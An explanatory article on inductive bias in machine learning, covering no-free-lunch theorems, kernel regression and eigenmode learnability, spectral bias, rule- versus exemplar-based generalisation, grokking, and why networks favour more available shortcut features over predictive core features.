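# Inductive bias and its limits: why learned systems rely on some features and discount others

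## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

An inductive bias is everything other than the training examples that makes a learning system choose one generalisation over another. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of having a programmer specify it. It applies to all such programs, from those that fit a straight line to a few points to the large language models behind chatbots. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a system that makes predictions about new cases must favour some of those rules for reasons beyond the examples. This bias also determines which properties of an input the system relies on and which it discounts, and so influences both its correct predictions and its mistakes.

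### Learning from labelled examples

The basic setting is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who has bought and tried some mangoes and now wants to tell good ones from bad by colour and softness. Each mango already tried is a training example, made up of an input (its colour and softness) and a label (good or bad). A feature is a property of the input that a model could use to predict the label. Colour and softness are easy for the shopper to observe. When the input is a photograph, however, it is a grid of colour values, and the model must first extract features such as "has wings" from it.

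A model is a function that takes any input and returns a label, and a learning algorithm is a procedure that takes training examples and returns a model. A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the network's outputs match the labels.

Training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among labelled examples not used in training. Test error is more useful to the shopper, who cares about mangoes not yet bought. A model generalises when its test error is low. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often each kind of example appears. Here, it is the stall and its usual mix of fruit.

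### What five mangoes leave open

Suppose the shopper notes whether the skin has a ripe colour, whether the fruit is soft, and whether it is fragrant. These three yes/no features give 2³ = 8 kinds of mango. A rule assigns "good" or "bad" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The shopper has tasted five kinds. The last three columns of the table show the labels from three rules that fit all five.

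| Ripe colour | Soft | Fragrant | Tasted | Colour alone | Colour and softness together | Any two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | good | good | good | good |
| yes | yes | no | good | good | good | good |
| no | yes | no | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| no | no | yes | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| no | no | no | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| no | yes | yes | ? | bad | bad | good |
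| yes | no | yes | ? | good | bad | good |
| yes | no | no | ? | good | bad | bad |

Each tasting eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five tastings reduce the list from 256 to 8. These eight rules are the eight ways of filling in the three question marks. For each untasted kind, four of them give "good" and four give "bad", so the shopper can't predict by taking the majority answer. A sixth tasting would halve the list again, but the rules left would still be evenly split on the other two kinds. Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, concludes that without a bias only memorisation is possible.

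The same count works for any finite problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data, and for each unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give each label. In the mango example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5.

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that if a learner accepts rules only because they agree with its examples, it has no basis for classifying anything it has not already seen. It therefore needs a bias, by which Mitchell meant any reason to prefer one rule to another apart from its agreement with the examples (a definition quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey). Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice or error.

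A bias can exclude some rules entirely. For example, the learner might consider only linearly separable rules, which give each feature a fixed number of points and answer "good" when the total passes a threshold. Nilsson shows a case with three yes/no features in which six labeled examples and this restriction leave only one rule, which settles the answers for the two unseen inputs. How much a restriction helps depends on which examples the learner sees. For the five mangoes above, this one removes one of the eight rules that fit them.

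A bias can also rank rules without forbidding any. A learner that prefers the fitting rule with the fewest features would choose colour alone, the only one-feature rule that fits, and could then judge all three untasted kinds. It would also ignore softness and fragrance from then on. If a mango is actually good when it has at least two of the three signs, this learner would misjudge two of the three untasted kinds, despite judging every tasted kind correctly.

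More data cannot always make up for an inductive bias that doesn't suit the problem. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The lines approximate energy well between closely spaced points, but past the last point the line rises or falls forever, while actual energy fluctuates. Adding more log entries will never make this method produce a curve that repeats.

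### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's argument concerns a learner with no bias. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) showed that one bias cannot be better than another in general, before anyone knows anything about the problem. This result is the best known of the "no-free-lunch" theorems.

In its simplest form, the theorem makes four assumptions. First, there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and one target function assigns each input its correct label, without noise. Second, error is measured by zero-one loss, which is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one. Third, only errors on inputs outside the training set count. Fourth, all possible target functions have equal weight. Then every learning algorithm has the same average error, 1 − 1/k for k labels, which is 50% when there are two. The proof uses the same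 counting argument as the mango example. Once the training labels are fixed, so is the algorithm's prediction on a given unseen input, and exactly one in k of the target functions that agree with those labels also agrees with the prediction.

It follows that for any two algorithms A and B, loosely speaking, A beats B on as many targets as B beats A. Wolpert applied this to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts it worst. If all targets are weighted equally, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation. Wolpert had also proved, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that a priori reasoning cannot link success on a training set to success outside it, so anyone who uses a method like cross-validation in practice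 is assuming something about the physical world.

The choice of loss matters. Wolpert pointed out that some algorithms are better than others a priori under quadratic loss, which is the square of the distance from the right answer. If the labels are 0 and 1, a learner that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 each time, while one that commits to 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. The first learner does better only because it hedges, and it has learned nothing about the unseen inputs.

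A learner with no initial bias cannot discover from past problems which bias tends to work. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the theorem one level up, treating each whole problem as a single input and its solution as the label. By the same count, past problems give no reason to expect one next problem over another. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which creatures survive each day by responding correctly to one input. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible response rules, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection improves later performance only if the starting population already leaned towards some rules.

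### The reply from real data

The result depends entirely on the assumption of equal weights, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue is wildly false for real problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Almost every string is incompressible. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance of drawing one that a program can shorten by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. Weighting all target functions equally therefore means testing learners almost entirely on noise, which contains nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues then used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including standard image collections and tables from unrelated fields. For most datasets, the compressed labels were far shorter than random labels would be,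 which rules out a uniform draw with very high confidence.

If real problems tend to have short descriptions, a general preference for simplicity can help with many of them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites the field's recent history as evidence. Engineers once built separate systems for images, text and tables because they thought each needed its own assumptions. They now use a single design, the transformer, for nearly all of them.

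Wilson also supplies a guarantee. Before seeing any data, give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over a random draw of n training examples,

expected error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a rule of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has an expected error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. For a rule of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the margin is 59 points, which is too large to be useful. If shorter rules get larger weights, a short rule that fits the data has a useful guarantee of low expected error.

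The bound does not guarantee that any short rule will fit. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a preference for simple rules protects against overfitting (low training error but high test error) only when it suits the problem. They add that which rules count as short depends on the language used to describe them, because for any set of weights, one can devise a code in which the heavily weighted rules are the short ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method.

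These objections seem right, but the reply still holds as an empirical claim. Wolpert's theorem rules out a bias that is best for all conceivable problems. One bias could still suit most of the problems that arise on Earth, and the compression results are good evidence that a broad preference for simplicity does. Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that the theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. That is too strong if it means forgetting why learners need such a preference. A bias that fits well on average can also fit badly on particular inputs.

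When data are uneven, a learner may also need fewer examples. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a sufficient number of examples that depends on how evenly the data are spread over the possibilities and can be far smaller than the number of possibilities. It also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions, so unevenness reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

### Where the bias comes from

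Engineers build some of a model's bias in deliberately, and much of the rest comes from choices made for other reasons. The most visible source is the architecture, the fixed structure of computations in which the weights are set. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filters at every position. It therefore favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, and what it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) cautions that whether one architecture outperforms another depends heavily on the data and the task.

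The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, can also include a preference. Wilson fits curves with a 15th-order polynomial, which is flexible enough to fit almost any data, and adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the points lie on a straight line, the straight line has the lowest loss, even though countless more complex curves also pass through every point. In Wilson's tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial and a more rigid 2nd-order one.

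When many settings of the weights fit equally well, the one a model learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Most optimisers are versions of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In linear regression with more weights than examples, infinitely many settings can fit perfectly, and gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers disagree about how much the optimiser's bias matters in large networks. Wilson cites experiments in which others drew weights at random until a setting fit, and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as conventionally trained ones. These results suggest that the optimiser's bias can help but isn't necessary for reasonably good generalisation.

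Data encoding is easier to overlook. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of tables, such as records for predicting airline delays, into a small image with one pixel per column, then trained convolutional networks on the images. The column order, which had no meaning in the original table, now determined which features were next to each other under a filter. The networks still performed well, which the team attributes to a preference for simple solutions that outweighed the mismatch.

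Pretraining a network on a large general collection of data before using it on a particular task gives it a bias that comes from data other than the task's own examples. Goldblum and colleagues had versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate binary sequences of ten symbols. Versions with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones. Versions pretrained on text showed an even stronger bias toward repetition.

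### In-distribution inputs and distribution shift

The standard theory assumes that the new inputs a learner meets come from the same source as its training inputs. In the account of Sterkenburg and colleagues, training examples and new cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution. They call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Under this assumption, a model's true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new draw, and test error estimates this risk.

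An in-distribution input is a new input drawn from the same source as the training examples, even if its kind is rare and the training set contains nothing similar. Distribution shift is a change in that source, or in how often it produces each kind of input, between training and use. Researchers disagree about how useful the notion of "in-distribution" is, though its definition is clear.

Suppose one mango in a thousand at a stall belongs to a variety that stays green when ripe. A shopper who tastes 200 mangoes has an 82% chance of meeting none of them. A green-ripe mango from that stall is still an in-distribution input, because the stall has always sold the variety. A model that misjudges every such mango adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to its true risk, and an ordinary test set would barely reveal the fault. If the stall changes supplier and half its mangoes are now the green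 variety, that is distribution shift, even though each mango is of a kind the stall could have sold before. The same fault now affects half the fruit.

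## What it means to interpolate between training examples

People often describe neural networks as interpolating between their training examples. "Interpolate" has three senses in machine learning, and a model can interpolate in one sense but not another.

### Three senses of interpolation

In the first sense, a model interpolates if it fits its training data exactly. All eight rules that fit the five tasted mangoes do this, though they disagree about the untasted kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 = 2. A network can fit its training sums exactly by storing each answer or by learning to add, but only learning to add works on new sums.

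In the second sense, a model interpolates when it predicts for an input inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolates when the input lies outside it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

By this definition, nearly all modern machine learning is extrapolation, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). An input lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction, and there are far more directions when inputs have many dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points.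 At d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

Test images also tend to fall outside the hull of the training images when a network's learned features are used instead of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took a network that turns each image into 512 numbers and had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they kept 10 of those numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. This dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since such networks still classify images well, the team concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

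In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. The networks had 128 neurons in their last hidden layer, but a second network could compress those 128 activities into four or eight numbers without reducing accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space, but hull membership there had no obvious relation to accuracy. The network was more likely to classify a test image correctly the nearer the image was to training examples, and this pattern was stronger in better networks. The study covered only small networks and two simple image collections, so its findings may not hold for larger models.

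That finding points to the third sense, which is predicting for a new input from the training examples that the model treats as similar to it. This is the useful sense for explaining why models discount features, because similarity, and therefore the model's answer, depends on how much each feature counts. Exact fit doesn't determine the answers to new inputs, and hull membership describes an input's position but not how the model arrives at its answer. Below, "interpolation" has this third meaning.

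### Kernel regression

Kernel regression interpolates in this sense by design. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives a similarity score for any two inputs. The popular Gaussian kernel gives identical inputs a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of training examples.
2. Find a coefficient aᵢ for each training example xᵢ such that the sum in step 3 reproduces every training label.
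3. For a new input x, compute its similarity to each training example and add up f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

Step 2 means solving n linear equations in n unknowns. Practitioners often add a small positive number, the ridge parameter, to each example's similarity with itself. This form of regularisation keeps the coefficients small but makes the fit inexact.

Suppose inputs have two features, s and c, each either +1 or −1. The model's representation stretches s threefold, so the input (s, c) sits at the point (3s, c). The stretch represents whatever makes s easier for the model to extract than c. The two training examples are (+1, +1), labelled plus, and (−1, −1), labelled minus. Both features predict the labels perfectly.

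The query (+1, −1) is at (3, −1) after the stretch. Its squared distance is 0² + 2² = 4 from the plus example at (3, 1) and 6² + 0² = 36 from the minus example at (−3, −1). With the Gaussian kernel exp(−squared distance/8), the similarities are 0.61 and 0.01. The coefficients are very close to +1 and −1, so the output is about 0.60 and the model predicts plus. If c decides the label, the correct label is minus. Without the stretch, both squared distances would be 4 and the output would be exactly 0. The convex hull of the two training points is the line segment between them, and the query lies outside it, so the model extrapolates in the second sense while interpolating in the third.

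Over all four possible inputs, the learned function is f = 0.8s + 0.2c. It gives the right answer on both training examples, so the training error does not show that the model gives c only a fifth of the weight.

### How much of each pattern a kernel learns

This 80/20 split is a case of a general result from Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. Any kernel splits into a sum of patterns:

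K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

Each φ is an eigenfunction, a function of the input, and the product of any two different eigenfunctions averages to zero over the inputs. Its eigenvalue λ measures how much it contributes to similarity. An eigenfunction and its eigenvalue form a mode. If the four inputs in the example are equally likely, the eigenfunctions are the constant function, s, c, and the product sc, with eigenvalues of about 0.41, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The eigenvalue of s is four times that of c, which gives the 80/20 split.

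Simon and colleagues measure how well a kernel learns a mode by training it on labels generated by that mode, then averaging the product of the prediction and the true label over all inputs. They call this average the mode's learnability. It is 0 if the model learns nothing of the mode and 1 if it learns the mode completely. With the two training examples above, the four modes have learnabilities of 0.81, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.19, which sum to 2.

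When the ridge parameter is zero, the sum equals the number of training examples for every kernel and every training set, so a kernel can learn one mode better only by learning others less well. With a positive ridge parameter, the sum is smaller. Simon and colleagues prove this exactly and describe it as a stronger version of Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, because it needs an average over only one complete set of modes instead of over every conceivable target.

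How the total divides among the modes depends on their eigenvalues. Averaged over random training sets, a mode with eigenvalue λ has a learnability of about

λ / (λ + κ),

where κ is a single number shared by all modes. Without regularisation, κ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities sum to n. Unlike the conservation law, this formula is an estimate. Its derivation replaces the modes with independent Gaussian variables, a step that Simon and colleagues justify by experiment.

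For three modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, one example gives learnabilities of 0.75, 0.23 and 0.03. With two examples, κ is about 0.0293 and the learnabilities rise to 0.97, 0.77 and 0.25, so the second example adds most to the middle mode. If the true rule depends equally on all three modes, the average prediction after two examples contains 97% of the first mode's contribution but only 25% of the third's. With a third example, all three learnabilities would reach 1.

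Training can initially increase test error. If c is the true rule in the earlier example, the learned function 0.8s + 0.2c has a mean squared error of 1.28, while always predicting 0 has an error of 1. Simon and colleagues show that when a mode's eigenvalue is small enough, the first few examples raise the expected test error, because the model fits the labels using modes that it learns more easily.

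A rule that is short to describe can also have a tiny eigenvalue, which makes it hard for a kernel to learn. One example is the parity rule, which gives one label when the number of "yes" features is odd and the other when it is even. For a broad class of kernels, including those of standard fully connected networks, Simon and colleagues prove that the learnability of parity over an odd number d of features is at most n/2^(d−1), where n is the number of training examples. With 21 features and 10,000 examples, this bound is below 1%.

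### Spectral bias

The same mathematics helps explain why neural networks tend to learn the slowly changing parts of a function first. Any function can be broken into waves, and low-frequency waves change slowly as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. It fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest. The researchers named this tendency spectral bias.

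Under the neural tangent kernel, two inputs are similar if the same small changes to the weights alter the network's output on both. Training a very wide network barely changes this kernel and amounts to kernel regression with it. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that such a network learns each of the kernel's eigenfunctions separately, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother patterns are easier to learn.

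In the simplest version of this account, the remaining error in a mode shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the mode's eigenvalue and t is training time. By t = 10, a mode with eigenvalue 1 has less than 0.01% of its error left, while modes with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.01 have about 37% and 90% left. Patterns with small eigenvalues therefore need both more examples and more training.

Rahaman and colleagues found signs of the effect in real images by adding wave-shaped noise to the labels of handwritten digits. High-frequency noise hardly affected the network's best performance on clean labels, because the network learned the digits before it fitted the noise. Low-frequency noise made that performance worse. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in modern image classifiers. Changes to training that improved accuracy on one standard image dataset tended to produce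 functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A uniform preference for smoothness therefore doesn't fully describe what good classifiers learn.

### Rules and exemplars

Cognitive psychologists have long distinguished two ways of sorting things into categories. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories. An exemplar-based learner compares a new case with remembered examples across all their features. In the extreme case, it copies the answer from the most similar example, as some video models appear to do.

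Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built a test that separates these two kinds of generalization. In their example, green objects are "daxes", purple ones are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. Every learner must classify a green circle, which it has not seen in training.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
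|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

The cue-conflict condition tests whether the learner finds one feature easier. The fall in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure measures how exemplar-based the learner is. The extra purple circle fits the colour rule, so a rule-based learner should not change its answer. But an exemplar-based learner becomes more likely to answer "fep", because the purple circle has the same shape as the query.

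Kernel regression shows this pull. With dax coded as +1 and fep as −1, the earlier kernel with neither feature stretched scores the green circle 0.61 in the zero-shot condition and 0.37 under partial exposure. Stretching shape threefold changes the partial-exposure score to −0.59, which corresponds to fep, the wrong label.

Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When training also included reviews from one class that contained the word, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Part of that fall reflects how easily the network learned to detect "film", since accuracy in the cue-conflict condition was only 19.7%, well below chance. The team also tested several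 pairs of features in photographs of celebrities, and a gap remained even after they controlled for differences in how easily the network learned each feature. Discarding the training photographs of blond people who were not male raised one network's accuracy at recognising blond men as male from about 60% to 75%.

The missing combination of features contributed more to the gap than the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label did. The extra examples create that correlation, but other mixtures of examples with the same correlation did far less harm.

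In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to small transformers trained on artificial data. When the examples were stored in the weights through training, the transformers followed the rule completely. When the examples were in the input instead, the same kind of model favoured neither label, as an exemplar-based learner would. With examples in the input, a language model with 70 billion weights, pretrained on web text, was partly rule-based, while one with a billion was almost purely exemplar-based. Pretraining on artificial problems that required rules also made small transformers follow rules from their input. Exemplar-based generalisation is therefore a common tendency in neural networks, but it depends on the model and its training.

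### Networks that learn a rule

Modular arithmetic provides more detailed evidence that networks can learn rules. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on half of all division problems modulo 97, with each number presented as an unrelated symbol. The network fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance for about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it was almost perfect. The team named this delayed generalisation "grokking". On a more complicated formula, networks memorised their examples but did not generalise within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the possible problems.

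In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113. The trained network represents the two numbers, a and b, as angles on a circle and combines them into the angle of their sum. It then scores each possible answer r using cos(w(a + b − r)), which is highest when r is the correct sum. The network uses five values of the frequency w, and their waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Removing those five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

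The rule had formed before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and finally lost its memorised answers under weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from in two-layer networks. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the best combination of size and alignment in the random starting weights wins. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels when the network combines the outputs of many neurons.

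In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied fixed kernels that treat numbers as interchangeable symbols, so that 5 is initially no closer to 6 than to 90. They proved that any such kernel must be trained on a constant fraction of all possible sums to generalise, however large the addition table. For suitably regularised two-layer networks that learn their own features, they proved that the required fraction shrinks as the table grows. They also measured the network's tangent kernel during training and found that it hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically.

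Methods other than neural networks can also learn exact rules from examples. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a kernel method that repeatedly estimates which directions in the input affect its predictions and adjusts its similarity measure accordingly. As with neural networks, its test accuracy on modular arithmetic rose from near zero to perfect. Interpolation, or predicting from similar examples, can therefore carry out an exact rule when the method has learned the right features.

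Explicit instruction can also help. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained language models to recite and apply the written rules of addition step by step. As few as 100 training examples, with numbers of up to five digits, were enough for the models to add numbers of up to twelve digits.

### How far kernel theory applies to trained networks

The eigenmode account is most reliable for networks whose tangent kernel stays nearly fixed. Simon and colleagues tested their formulas on networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, using artificial problems and two-class image tasks, and the predictions matched closely. In one experiment, the match was still good with only 20 neurons per layer. But a good match on such simple tasks does not show that the kernel stays fixed in a large model trained for a long time.

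When a network learns its own features, its measure of similarity between inputs changes during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a network in the fixed-kernel regime as effectively a fixed feature extractor, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that such a kernel cannot capture feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues instead that one can define meaningful features that change during training even in this regime. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature, since a fixed kernel still compares inputs the same way throughout training.

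Current work tries to describe how the kernel changes during training. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews several theories that treat grokking as a move from a nearly fixed kernel to learned features, and derives an equation for how the task-relevant parts of the kernel develop. Until such theories cover large networks, the kernel's eigenvalues at the start of training are a reasonable guide to what a network learns first, but a weaker guide to what it has learned by the end.

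Letting the kernel change freely would also make the theory trivial. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that any learning algorithm counts as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the training data, because the product of the trained model's outputs on two inputs can serve as their similarity. Every correct answer and every error would then count as interpolation. To predict which inputs a network will get wrong, researchers need to measure its similarities before they see its errors, for example by computing the tangent kernel or running a partial-exposure test.

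## Why some features count for more than others

In the kernel example, the model relied more on s than on c because its representation stretched s. Trained networks often favour one feature in the same way, although nobody sets the stretch by hand. How much a network relies on a feature depends partly on how reliably the feature indicates the answer and partly on how easily the network can extract it.

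### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct answer in the training data. Its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it, apart from its predictivity. A salient feature is a highly available one. To vary these two properties separately, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated artificial data with two features: a core feature, which is at least as predictive as the other, and a shortcut, which is more available. Each example takes five steps:

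1. Draw a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from bell curves centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. Both have variance 1, and within each class their correlation is 0.6.
3. Multiply each value by its own amplification factor α and place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space.
4. If a feature's nesting depth η is above zero, pass the result through η layers of a random nonlinear network, which a model must then undo to recover the value.
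5. Add the two results to get the input x.

The predictivity of feature i is the probability that its value has the same sign as the label:

ρᵢ = P(y = sign(zᵢ)).

A feature's predictivity depends only on μᵢ. It is 0.9 when μᵢ = 1.28 and 0.85 when μᵢ = 1.04. Amplification and nesting change only the feature's availability.

Some use of the shortcut is sensible here, because it carries information about the label. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with that classifier. They present n = 900 probe inputs, spread evenly over a grid of shortcut and core values, and compute

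reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where ŷ is 1 if the model predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Then

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples with two features, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut whose predictivity they varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core feature. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive.

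In a test with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. A typical network applies a nonlinear function between its layers, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without such functions, a network is linear and can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks also favoured a feature near the surface over one nested under several random layers when both were equally amplified.

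The team then applied the same design to images. Each image contained a circle, whose colour gave the shortcut value, and a square, whose colour gave the core value. The circle covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network over-relied on it even though its colour was less predictive than the square's. Size may therefore help explain why classifiers of photographs rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object does.

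### Why linear networks can cancel amplification

If a feature's values become 64 times larger, a linear model can make the same predictions with a weight 64 times smaller. So when the data determine a single best set of weights, a linear model trained to the optimum makes the same predictions whether or not the feature was amplified.

Hermann and colleagues reach a similar result by analyzing the kernel's eigenfunctions. They consider very wide two-layer networks, assume that inputs vary little within each class, and replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Under these assumptions, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Making a feature more available changes the size of the learned function but not its shape, so neither feature gains an advantage.

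The ReLU kernel has two such eigenfunctions. One takes opposite values on the two classes and the other takes the same value on both. Rescaling a feature changes how much of each goes into the learned function, and so changes its shape. Hermann and colleagues measure how sensitive the shape is to each feature's scale, and prove that the network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

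If the features are equally predictive, the model always relies more on the more available one. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the model relies more on the shortcut once its amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. That threshold is only as accurate as the approximations used to derive it. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so a small rescaling has a minute effect. The theorem establishes the direction of the bias but does not reliably predict its size.

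Linear networks can also easily lose their neutrality between features. If two features always agree in the training data, many combinations of weights fit equally well, and the combination that training reaches depends on which feature the network learns faster.

### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, also called log loss. For two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output multiplied by the label. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. When gradient descent updates any weight, it multiplies that example's contribution by 1/(1 + eᵐ). This shared factor lets one feature hold back another:

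1. At the start the margin is near 0, so the factor is 0.5 and every useful feature receives a strong signal.
2. The network learns the easier feature faster, because changes to the relevant weights have a larger effect on the output.
3. The easier feature raises the margin. At a margin of 5, the factor is about 0.007.
4. The signal for the harder feature is now some 75 times weaker than at the start, although the network has hardly learned it.

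Suppose a linear model has two features that always match the label in training, one with values of ±3 and the other with values of ±1. If both weights start at zero, the first grows three times as fast, and its feature contributes nine times as much to the output. When the margin reaches 5, the first feature supplies 4.5 of it and the second supplies 0.5, although the second would have supplied all 5 if it were the only feature. If the two features conflict on a new input, the output favours the first by 4, so the model is confidently wrong when the second feature indicates the correct label.

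The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features starve rarer ones of gradient. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues define the term generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and occur together in the same examples. The proof assumes a very wide network whose tangent kernel stays fixed. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here combines predictivity with availability.

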